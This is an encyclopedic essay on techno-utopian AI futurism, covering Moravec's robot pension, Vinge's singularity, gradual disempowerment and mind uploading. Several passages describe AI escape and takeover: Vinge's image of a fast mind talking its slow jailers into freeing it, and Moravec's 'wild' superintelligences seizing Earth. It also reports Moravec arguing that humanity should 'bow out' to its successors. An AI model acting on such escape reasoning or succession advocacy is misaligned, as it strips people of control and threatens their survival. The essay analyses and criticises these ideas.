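# Techno-utopian futurism and human welfare in artificial intelligence

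## The idea that machines will make humans obsolete

Techno-utopian futurism in artificial intelligence is the expectation that machines will surpass humans in practically every ability, and the hope that this will be good. Its adherents expect humans to become obsolete, with machines doing everything people do, better and more cheaply. Most also expect superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human at practically everything. Many sympathise with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death.

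A related term, the singularity, refers to the predicted point when machines become so intelligent that humans can no longer foresee or follow events. The term began in mathematics and science fiction and has since spread to the business press. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* presented views on the singularity from six AI executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers.

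### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two of the best-known advocates, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were both building machines before they became famous for predictions.

Moravec, an Austrian-born roboticist, spent the 1970s at Stanford University working on a robot called the Cart. Moravec (1980) recounts in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* that Stanford mechanical engineers built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how someone on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. Moravec wrote the program that let the Cart steer itself by television camera. It was about the size of a card table and moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes. It completed several 20-metre indoor courses, taking about five hours on each. Outdoors, Moravec reported, it avoided two obstacles and hit the third.

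That slowness led him to forecasting, which he began well before he had finished the robot. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far his equipment fell short of an animal's nervous system. The laboratory's computer took at least 160 seconds to perform one simple filtering operation on a million-pixel picture. He estimated that human vision performs ten thousand such operations every second, making it 1.6 million times faster. He then reduced that gap by a factor of about ten, reasoning that a clever program could skip some of the work. Moravec found the result encouraging because computing speed was getting cheaper. If speed was the main obstacle, machines able to think as well as people might begin to appear in about ten years. They did not appear by then, but he kept the argument with later dates and expanded on it in *Mind Children*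 (1988). *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) proposed that taxes on robot industries should pay everyone a lifelong pension.

Kurzweil is an American inventor whose first successes were in pattern recognition. Clason's *Ray Kurzweil* dates his public debut to 1965, when he appeared on television as a teenager with a computer he had built and programmed to compose music. His best-known product, the Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976, read print aloud to blind people. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, it scanned a page line by line, recognised letters in any typeface, worked out pronunciation from stored rules and spoke the words through a synthesizer. He later made an electronic keyboard that reproduced the sound of a grand piano, and then speech recognition systems. His first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, came out in 1990. He expects people to merge with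 AI by 2045. According to the Hungarian news site itmania.hu, he still stood by his earlier dates in September 2026.

So both men knew about computers, but knowing how to make a robot navigate a room doesn't obviously qualify someone to say what should happen to the human race.

### Forerunners, 1863 to 1993

The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent *The Press* of Christchurch a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to clocks and steam engines. He wrote that machines too had descended from simple ancestors, and that their usefulness to people had played the part of natural selection. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would become to machines what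 horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it.

Butler's letter is at least half a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, but it also makes a serious argument about welfare. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them. He recognized that this reason would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and wrote that their dependence would last "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed".

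J. D. Bernal instead expected altered human beings to succeed ordinary ones. He was an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, and three of his protégés won Nobel prizes (McCray, 2015, *Worldly Devils*). In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". He imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with plenty of time for dancing and love affairs. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood and wire its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal reasoned that surgeons who could connect a nerve to a wire could also connect one brain to another, so he expected groups of people to fuse into compound minds that outlived their members. Unaltered humans would dwindle and survive, if at all, as a curiosity.

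Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He thought it possible that a class of technicians and experts, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves and leave for space, while everyone else kept the Earth. The Earth might then become "a human zoo", run so skilfully that its inhabitants never suspected it.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about the risks and opportunities of AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those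 activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good's argument is weakest where it infers an "explosion". His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would stay large. If each generation adds only half as much ability as the one before, the improvements go on forever but never total more than twice the first. Whether real self-improvement fades like that or compounds is an engineering question that Good's definition doesn't answer.

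Good also attached a condition that quotations often omit. A page of Good quotations on organism.earth ends the sentence after he calls the machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes the rest of the sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough" to explain how people can stay in charge of it. The condition anticipates what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good. It mattered a great deal because Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

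Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the word "singularity" at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The word alludes to the edge of a black hole, beyond which the familiar rules stop applying. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Good's deadline, which passed long ago, that period has not yet ended.

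He had no confidence that machines could be kept docile. If you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, he suggested, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build the version without them.

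### Four fates for people

These writers use similar language about heirs and successors for outcomes that would feel very different to the people living through them. An invented person, Doreen, a 52-year-old pharmacist in Leeds, can illustrate the difference.

Doreen might be **kept in comfort**. Machines take over dispensing, and then the rest of pharmacy. She stays the same woman in the same house and lives on a pension funded by taxes on robot companies. Her main worry is whether the payments will continue, since nobody needs her work any more.

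Doreen might be **merged with machines**. Devices connect her brain to a computer, where she does some of her thinking, and she can keep working at a level no unaided pharmacist could reach. Over the years the machine does more of the thinking and her brain does less, but there is no single day on which the old Doreen stops existing. Vinge, who rather liked this route, still wondered about a mind that has grown so far beyond its beginnings: "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Doreen may also be unable to afford the upgrade, and an early reader of Vinge's paper raised the cruder problem that the first people to get it would form a "rather sinister elite".

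Doreen might be copied into a machine. A scanner records the structure of her brain, and a computer runs a program that has her memories and answers to her name. If the scan leaves her unharmed, there are now two Doreens. If it destroys her brain, either she has moved into the machine or she has died and left an excellent imitation. Which is true depends on what a person is, and a better scanner would not settle that question.

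Or Doreen might be **replaced**. She dies, eventually so does the last human being, and the machines carry on. This could happen without a war if people had fewer children until there were none. It could also happen without hatred, because human survival takes scarce resources and an AI might have other uses for them. The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, summed up this danger as indifference rather than malice. Some later thinkers call the replacement of humanity as the leading intelligence "succession" and welcome it, but whatever good came of it would not benefit Doreen.

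Forecasters switch between these fates too easily. Moravec wrote in 1994 that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or will have "transformed itself into something quite new". He treats these as two descriptions of one event, but Doreen might survive the transformation, whereas she would die if she were succeeded. The fates can also happen one after another or to different people, as in Bernal's book, where some people live on in cylinders and the rest are kept in a zoo.

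### Judging the outcome

Human welfare means how people fare, and comfort is only part of it. Four questions cover most of what is at stake:

- Do people survive?
- How are they provided for?
- Who decides?
- What makes their lives good?

Bernal's zoo shows why one or two of the four questions would not be enough. Its inhabitants survive and have everything they need. They enjoy their bodies, their arts and their religions, so the zoo also does tolerably well on the fourth question, at least if a good life can rest on a deception. But it fails completely on the question of who decides. Bernal wrote of keeping the masses in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom", and he thought the arrangement ought to please both sides. Butler's contented human livestock are in much the same position. The four questions apply equally to every case from Moravec's robot economy to the dispute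 of November 2026 over handing control to AI.

### Three claims that travel together

Bernal opened his book by complaining that human reason had never learnt to separate "the future of desire and the future of fate". The literature on machine successors similarly tends to combine the separate claims that machines will surpass us, that nobody can stop this, and that it is good.

In a few paragraphs of his 1976 essay, Moravec argues that machines as clever as people will be cheaper to make and will improve themselves, so "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". He expects societies with more machines and fewer people to outgrow their competitors, until the proportion of people approaches zero. He thinks we should be glad, because everyone dies anyway and our only immortality lies in our children and our culture.

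The claim that machines will surpass us is a technical forecast. Moravec's ten-year deadline and Good's deadline of the end of the twentieth century have both passed, which counts against their dates and methods but does not show that machines can't surpass us. Vinge wrote that he could be wrong if brains compute far more than most experts assumed, or if designing ever more complex hardware resists automation. Progress would then level off and nothing would ever "wake up".

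Whether anyone can stop it is a political question. Vinge argues that all advances in automation bring such a large economic or military advantage that a government that bans them merely ensures "that someone else will get them first". This is a serious reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it does not prove restraint impossible, because it assumes that rivals could never agree on a ban and enforce it. Vinge himself compared the process to an avalanche, but conceded that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

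No forecast can establish that human obsolescence would be good. Moravec's best argument for it is that a virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun will sooner or later threaten everything on Earth, and more capable descendants will stand a better chance of surviving. This is a decent case for building capable machines, but a much weaker one for letting the human share of civilisation fall to zero, since humans would then be lost just as they would be to an asteroid. Moravec replied that the machine society could carry along the information in our minds and genes, and "for its own benefit probably should". Like Butler before him, he was relying on the machines to find people useful.

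A writer can also accept one of the three claims without accepting the others. In his letter, Butler treats the rise of the machines as nearly certain and demands a war against them. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible at all, but could not decide whether it was a dream or a nightmare. Moravec accepted all three claims and worked out in some detail how people would live once robots had taken their jobs.

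## Moravec's robot economy and its pension for humanity

Moravec's plan for human welfare starts with an estimate of how much computing a brain does, which he used to predict when people would lose their jobs. He published one version of the estimate in *Mind Children* (1988), set out four generations of robots and a pension scheme in his 1994 talk, and revised the figures for *Robot* (1999).

### From the retina to the brain

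To compare brains with computers, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job he could also give to a program. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement before it passes a picture to the brain. Robot vision programs do much the same thing, and he had been writing them for years. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, worked through the sum:

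- A program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
- The retina makes about a million detections per image, so matching it for one image takes 100 million instructions.
- It handles about ten images a second, so keeping up with it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

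Moravec based his estimate for the retina on real programs, but to extend it to the whole brain he assumed that brain tissue computes about as much as an equal amount of retina. He measured that amount differently over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in brains and circuits, which gave about 1 million MIPS. In *Mind Children* he scaled up the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 million. In *Robot* he scaled by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 million. In *Rise of the Robots*, written for Scientific American in 1999, he used weight. A 1,500-gram brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded that up to 100 million.

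So the estimate grew a hundredfold in about 25 years, but this hardly changes the date. Moravec reckoned that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every year in the 1990s. A hundredfold error is fewer than seven doublings, so it would delay the date by about seven years, or ten if each doubling takes eighteen months.

Moravec's bigger gamble was his belief that intelligence would follow once computers were fast enough. John McCarthy, his adviser and the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy also refereed *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication and called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He complained, however, that Moravec's ideas for building nanocomputers involved wishful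 thinking that the book didn't sufficiently acknowledge.

The economist Robin Hanson pressed the point harder in Hanson and Moravec (1998), arguing that researchers in many branches of AI believed they were short of encoded knowledge, and that if they were right, there was no reason for progress to track computing power. Moravec answered that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them", but said his assumption would be wrong if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill.

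### Four generations of robots

Universal robots are machines that can switch between jobs as a computer switches between programs. Moravec expected them to retrace the evolution of animal minds, with each generation lasting about ten years.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1994 talk) | MIPS (1999 article) | Rough animal equivalent | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Finds its way about and handles objects |
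| 2 | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from reward and punishment |
| 3 | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in simulation |
| 4 | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

The generations of robots differ in how they handle household problems. If part of a kitchen worktop is awkwardly small, a first-generation robot fails, and the owner has to rearrange the kitchen or find other software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds a way round. A third-generation robot tries the task many times in its own simulation before acting. A fourth-generation robot that is told the bath is running works out that it will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

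The 1994 figures all come from one trend line. Moravec thought that computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold every ten, and each generation in the talk has about thirty times the power of the one before. The dates are therefore no more reliable than the assumption that ability rises with computing power.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, called his schedule "probably too bold in the short run", and it was. By 2010 people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but not a person-sized machine to dust the shelves and take out the rubbish. The deadline that matters for welfare is around 2040. Moravec told the science fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, that he expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by then.

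### How the pension works

Moravec's 1994 argument begins with how money circulates. Some people work in primary industries such as farming and manufacturing, and others sell them services. A factory worker pays for a haircut, and the hairdresser spends the money on food. If robots run the farms and factories, the displaced workers can become hairdressers or entertainers, but robots don't buy haircuts. Money still flows into the primary industries when people buy food, but less and less of it returns as wages. Prices fall, and so do customers' incomes. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

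Moravec didn't expect things to go that far, because the owners of the robot firms would still have money to spend. Everyone else would live by serving a hereditary rich class, and he thought a majority with votes and plenty of free time would refuse to accept this.

Moravec thought voters' easiest tool in the United States would be social security, the state pension, which already moves money from workers to retired people. He expected the government to top it up from general taxes once there were too few workers to support the baby boomers. Voters could then enlarge the top-up, fund it through corporate taxes on robot firms, and keep lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He wanted to keep the word "pension" because it described "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

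Moravec admitted in an earlier interview with Blair, *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the scheme went against his "free-market reflexes". But he said redistribution was the only answer, since there is no point in giving people strong incentives to work when even their best work can't match a machine's. This is a good argument. The usual objection to generous benefits is that they discourage work, which doesn't matter if nobody needs the work.

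Moravec also thought that people would enjoy retirement. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could fish or pick berries for an afternoon and then spend several days with their children and friends, so he saw the robot economy as a return to old habits, or "paradise with plumbing". But the forager's fishing fed somebody, whereas nobody would go hungry if a pensioner in the robot economy did nothing. Some people would be delighted by that, but others would miss being needed, even with a bigger pension.

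### Wages and taxes under full automation

Economists have since modelled the step that Moravec took for granted, the disappearance of wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treated output as the product of physical capital (machines, computers and robots) and thinking, which people or AI can supply. In one version of their model, the share of national income that goes to human work is proportional to

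(H/S)^ω

where H is human thinking, S is all thinking combined, and ω measures how easily AI can stand in for people. If ω is positive, AI can do every essential task alone. As AI grows, H/S then shrinks towards zero, and the human share of income shrinks towards zero with it. With ω at 0.5, for example, cutting H/S from one hundredth to one ten-thousandth cuts the human share by a factor of ten. If ω is negative, AI remains a tool that needs a person. The supply of human thinking then limits how much thinking gets done in total, so H/S settles at a level above zero and workers keep a substantial share however good the tool becomes.

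Growiec and colleagues expected physical capital to grow most slowly, so its owners, rather than the owners of software, would eventually collect nearly all the income. They concluded that taxes on wages would achieve little, and that governments would have to tax capital or give everyone some of it, an idea called universal basic capital. Their conclusion supports Moravec's choice of what to tax. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that because AI raises total output, some redistribution can leave every kind of worker better off. But its model taxes the workers who gain most from AI to help the others, which only works while people still earn wages.

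To illustrate the size of the tax, suppose a country of one million people produces £40 billion a year. Wages take 60% of it, roughly their share in the United States, and firms keep the remaining £16 billion. The government wants to pay a pension of £20,000 a year entirely from a tax on firms' income.

| Stage (illustrative) | Output | Firms' income | Who gets the pension | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
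| No automation | £40bn | £16bn | Everyone | 125% |
| Halfway, wages at 30% of output | £60bn | £42bn | Half the people | 24% |
| Full automation, no growth | £40bn | £40bn | Everyone | 50% |
| Full automation, output tripled | £120bn | £120bn | Everyone | 17% |

Paying everyone is impossible at the start but fairly cheap by the end, which supports Moravec's idea of lowering the retirement age gradually. In the last row, people receive £20,000 of the £120,000 output per head, and their share will keep falling if the pension stays fixed while the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues favoured tying a basic income to capital income for this kind of reason.

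### When robots outbid people

A pension also has to keep up with the price of necessities. In *Robot*, Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America. When the Panama isthmus rose, placental mammals moved in from the north and wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robots would do the same to people without meaning any harm, because robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes gave people "some breathing room". Joy (2000) quoted the passage with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us*.

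Suppose Doreen, the pharmacist from Leeds, lives on the £20,000 pension in the fully automated country. She spends £8,000 on housing, heating and food, which need land and energy, and £12,000 on everything else. Robots cut the cost of everything else by 90%, to £1,200. But robot firms also need land and electricity, and they bid up prices until her housing, heating and food cost five times as much, or £40,000. The same standard of living now costs her £41,200, more than twice her pension, even though the country is three times as rich as before. The government can still cover this by raising the tax from 17% to 34%. If land and energy prices rise fifteenfold, however, supporting everyone costs more than the country's entire income.

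Moravec's comparison overlooks the important fact that humans, unlike marsupials, will own land when the robots arrive. If robots bid up land prices, someone who owns a house and a share of some farmland could become richer, while a renter could be ruined. So the distribution of land and other property before automation may matter as much as the tax rate afterwards.

It also matters which country the owners live in. When Blair asked about poorer countries, Moravec answered that they could tax any robot company that settled there, and cited Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as places where "almost everybody is rich". That is only true if you leave out the foreign workers, who make up most of the population in both. An AI company can also serve a country without settling there. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that uses AI owned in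 the United States or China. In the model, the profits leave as licence fees, which the British government would struggle to tax, and foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital, or almost all of it if the fees rise with automation. Doreen's pension would then depend on taxing companies that are accountable to voters in another country.

### Keeping the firms obedient

Moravec expected robots to hopelessly outclass people in every area except politics. He argued that there would be no reason to give robots the vote, so "the vote will be one of the very few advantages humans retain". Voters' main job would be to protect their retirement benefits. He had no qualms about keeping cleverer beings in bondage, because their makers could build them to enjoy it.

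By then, he expected companies to run without human employees or investors. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes them as "owned only nominally by people". Fines would still work on such a company, but there would be nobody to imprison, so Moravec wanted to build the law into it. A reasoning system would make the company's plans, and a much simpler system of rewards and penalties would set its goals. Voters would write company law, human rights and competition rules into the simpler system. A company built this way would have no motive to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, "police" clauses would make other companies cut off its supplies or use force against it, and competition rules would break up any company that grew too large.

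Platt saw that robot firms would compete with each other, and that competition would reward whoever found a loophole. The police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, so the arrangement still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it. He thought that drafting these laws would occupy the best minds of the century. This is a remarkable concession about a scheme meant to keep everyone alive. Moravec also said that governments could, if necessary, punish disobedient companies with "force purchased from other companies", so voters would ultimately depend on some robot firms to control others.

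### Would voters keep control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every machine obeys the law. In its account, governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI takes over all these roles, elections may continue, but a government would have much less to fear from ignoring the results.

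The pension makes this worse. Kulveit and colleagues called the problem a shifted burden, because when the state steps in to fix the economy, people depend even more on the state. Doreen's old employer paid her because it needed a pharmacist, but now she relies for food on a pension from a government that doesn't need her for anything.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the rentier state as its main example. Such a state lives on oil or similar income and has little need to tax its people. Moravec held up two rentier states as models, but the paper treats them as a warning and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government looks after most of its citizens fairly well but gives them almost no say in how it rules. That is more awkward for Moravec than poverty would be, because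 it shows that a generous pension needn't come with political power. Norway has both oil money and democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. This fits the paper's advice to pass the taxes while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as the main driver of change and shows society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Every feedback in its account makes matters worse, whereas people faced with a threat organise, protest and change course. The same objection applies to I. J. Good and Moravec, who both wrote as if people would mostly adapt to the machines. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argued that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public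 opinion, and that AI-run security forces could make protest much less effective. Jedlička's argument makes resistance likely but doesn't show that it would succeed.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers more briefly that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people will keep voting, but they doubt whether the votes will still change anything. Moravec's voters have their best chance early on, while the economy still needs their work and a strike still hurts, but they may not see the danger by then. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise as automation begins and collapse shortly before it is complete.

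### The Exes and the end of the pension

People who wanted to keep up with the machines could replace parts of their bodies and brains, or perhaps move their minds into computers. Moravec thought an enhanced person, with no company law built in, could be extremely dangerous. His compromise let people on Earth improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a home in space, where they could do as they liked.

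Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", short for ex-humans, and used the same name for robot companies whose parent firms on Earth had failed. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and others would use its materials and useful thoughts. The emigration rule protects the pensioners from dangerous neighbours but also weakens them, because it leaves the supervision of superintelligent companies to people who have agreed to stay roughly as clever as humans. Anyone who becomes capable enough to do the job well must leave and lose the vote.

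In 1994 Moravec suggested that robot companies might defend the planet if the Exes became a threat. A year later he told Platt how he expected things to end. A company would go bankrupt and leave its research station in space with nobody in charge, which would produce "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would multiply, compete and turn the material around them into better computers, and eventually they would want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he believed that "the takeover will be swift and painless", because people would not understand what had happened to them. He added that the machines would probably find their ancestors interesting enough to recreate them in a simulation.

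Moravec never meant the pension to last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", that the future belonged to the "wild" ones, and that humans ought to "bow out" when they could no longer contribute. He regarded the machines as humanity's children and saw nothing sad in parents dying before their children. But parents normally die of old age, and the takeover would kill people who still had decades to live. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this progress, Moravec said that "they'll get used to it". He also pointed out that nobody would have to buy a robot, but refusing a housecleaning robot would not give anyone on Earth a choice about whether the "wild" superintelligences arrived.

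### Where the employment forecast stands

Moravec put the probability of his projection at 50% or more and told Platt that Europe already showed the first signs. He believed unemployment there was up to around 15% and said that "essentially this will never reverse". It has since reversed, and the European Union's unemployment rate was about 6% in 2024.

The evidence from 2026 is much more favorable to Moravec. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each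 scored about 21%.

The index covers only projects that somebody can finish on a computer and send to a client, so the result doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. It leaves out plumbing, nursing and most of what Doreen does at the counter. Even within its range, the best model falls short on more than half the projects, and a client needs somebody to identify which ones.

The employment figures are harder to interpret. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that employers never made rather than from layoffs, and the two organizations name AI only as a possible cause.

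They have good reason to be cautious. The 1.5 million figure assumes the old trend is a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise, and a gap from that trend doesn't show what caused it. White-collar employment had also been falling for two and a half years when the best agent could still complete only one freelance project in forty, so AI can hardly have been replacing whole workers for most of that period. It could have cut hiring in other ways, by making existing staff faster or by leading managers to wait and see. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predicted that firms would invest less in human skills before the machines were ready.

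Jobs also seem to be under threat in a different order from the one Moravec expected. He thought robots would start with cleaning, deliveries and factory work, and would learn to reason last, in the 2030s. Yet in a 1994 talk, he made a point that helps explain why office work might go first. Evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting sight and movement, he said, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people do it badly. Growiec and colleagues likewise thought that human hands might take longer to replace than human brains.

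## Moravec's proposal to move minds into machines

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He argued that genetic engineering wouldn't help enough, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second while computer components switch billions of times. He dismissed a genetically improved human as "just a second-rate kind of robot". A human brain in a robot body would be just as slow, so he proposed taking the mind out of the brain, a procedure now known as mind uploading.

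### The operation

In Moravec's proposal, the patient lies awake with a numbed skull, next to a computer that has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models what that layer of tissue does. The program receives the same signals as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its output nearly matches the tissue's.

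The patient then gets a button. While they press it, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body "goes into spasms and dies", and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes up in a new one. They can now think a thousand times faster and keep backup copies in case of accidents.

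The idea of replacing a brain bit by bit is older than this version. Platt recounts that Moravec used it in high school, when another student insisted that no machine could be truly human. Moravec asked him to imagine replacing neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say when the humanness would disappear. Philosophers were publishing similar scenarios by 1980. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) described an earlier version of the surgery that went through the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons, with a button test for each. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so testing one clump per second would take about 27 years.

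### Why the patient is supposed to survive

Moravec's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain computes, so a powerful enough computer could do whatever it does.
2. A person is the pattern of that activity, and the cells merely carry it.
3. The same pattern can run on a different machine.
4. Therefore a person whose pattern runs on a different machine has survived.

Moravec called the second premise pattern identity. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He contrasted this with "body identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as their particular body does.

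The usual evidence for pattern identity is that the body's matter is replaced during life anyway. Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, pointed out that even long-lived cells such as neurons replace their molecules within weeks, and compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. This is good evidence that people can survive a change of molecules. But the new molecules go into the same kind of living cell, so it doesn't show that people can survive without neurons.

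The argument also conflates two questions that the philosopher David Chalmers separated in a 2010 paper, partly reprinted as Chalmers (2014) in *Mind Uploading*. The first is whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. The second is whether the upload would be you. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would be as conscious as you are, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not keep you alive.

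### Penrose and the fading patient

The British mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and found the operation "horrific". He suspected that a patient wouldn't notice losing a small part of the brain. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and awareness would fade while the computer kept running.

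If he is right, the button is useless, because the patient has to judge the simulation with a brain that is receiving signals from it. If the program sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference even if there is one.

Chalmers (1995) gives the best reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose silicon chips can do everything neurons do except produce consciousness, and a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one by one. Consciousness might vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would end all experience, which is hard to believe. Otherwise it would fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a half-replaced man called Joe at a basketball game, who sees tepid pink where he once saw bright red. Because his chips send the same signals as the neurons they replaced, Joe still raves about the bright red uniforms and complains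 about noise he barely hears. He is conscious, rational and healthy, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. We know of no being like that, so Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably doesn't fade.

This makes Penrose's worry less likely but doesn't remove it, since no one has ever observed a person whose brain is half silicon. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen argues that if consciousness has vague boundaries, and the brain activity behind it works only as a whole, then it could end during the replacements without the person ever being in a state like Joe's.

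Penrose's deeper objection was to the first premise. He complained, correctly, that Moravec never told readers it was controversial. Some critics, such as the philosopher John Searle, accept that a computer could imitate a brain but deny that the imitation would be conscious. Penrose went further and argued that a computer couldn't even imitate a brain. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that these statements are true, so their minds must be doing something other than following rules.

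Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, answered with a comic dialogue in which a robot offers Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Penrose can't believe it without making a mistake. The fictional Penrose objects that this is only the old liar paradox. The robot's better argument is that a real machine mind's rules would be far too long for him to read. To know that a statement that those rules can't prove is true, he would have to know that the rules are consistent, and he has no special ability to know that.

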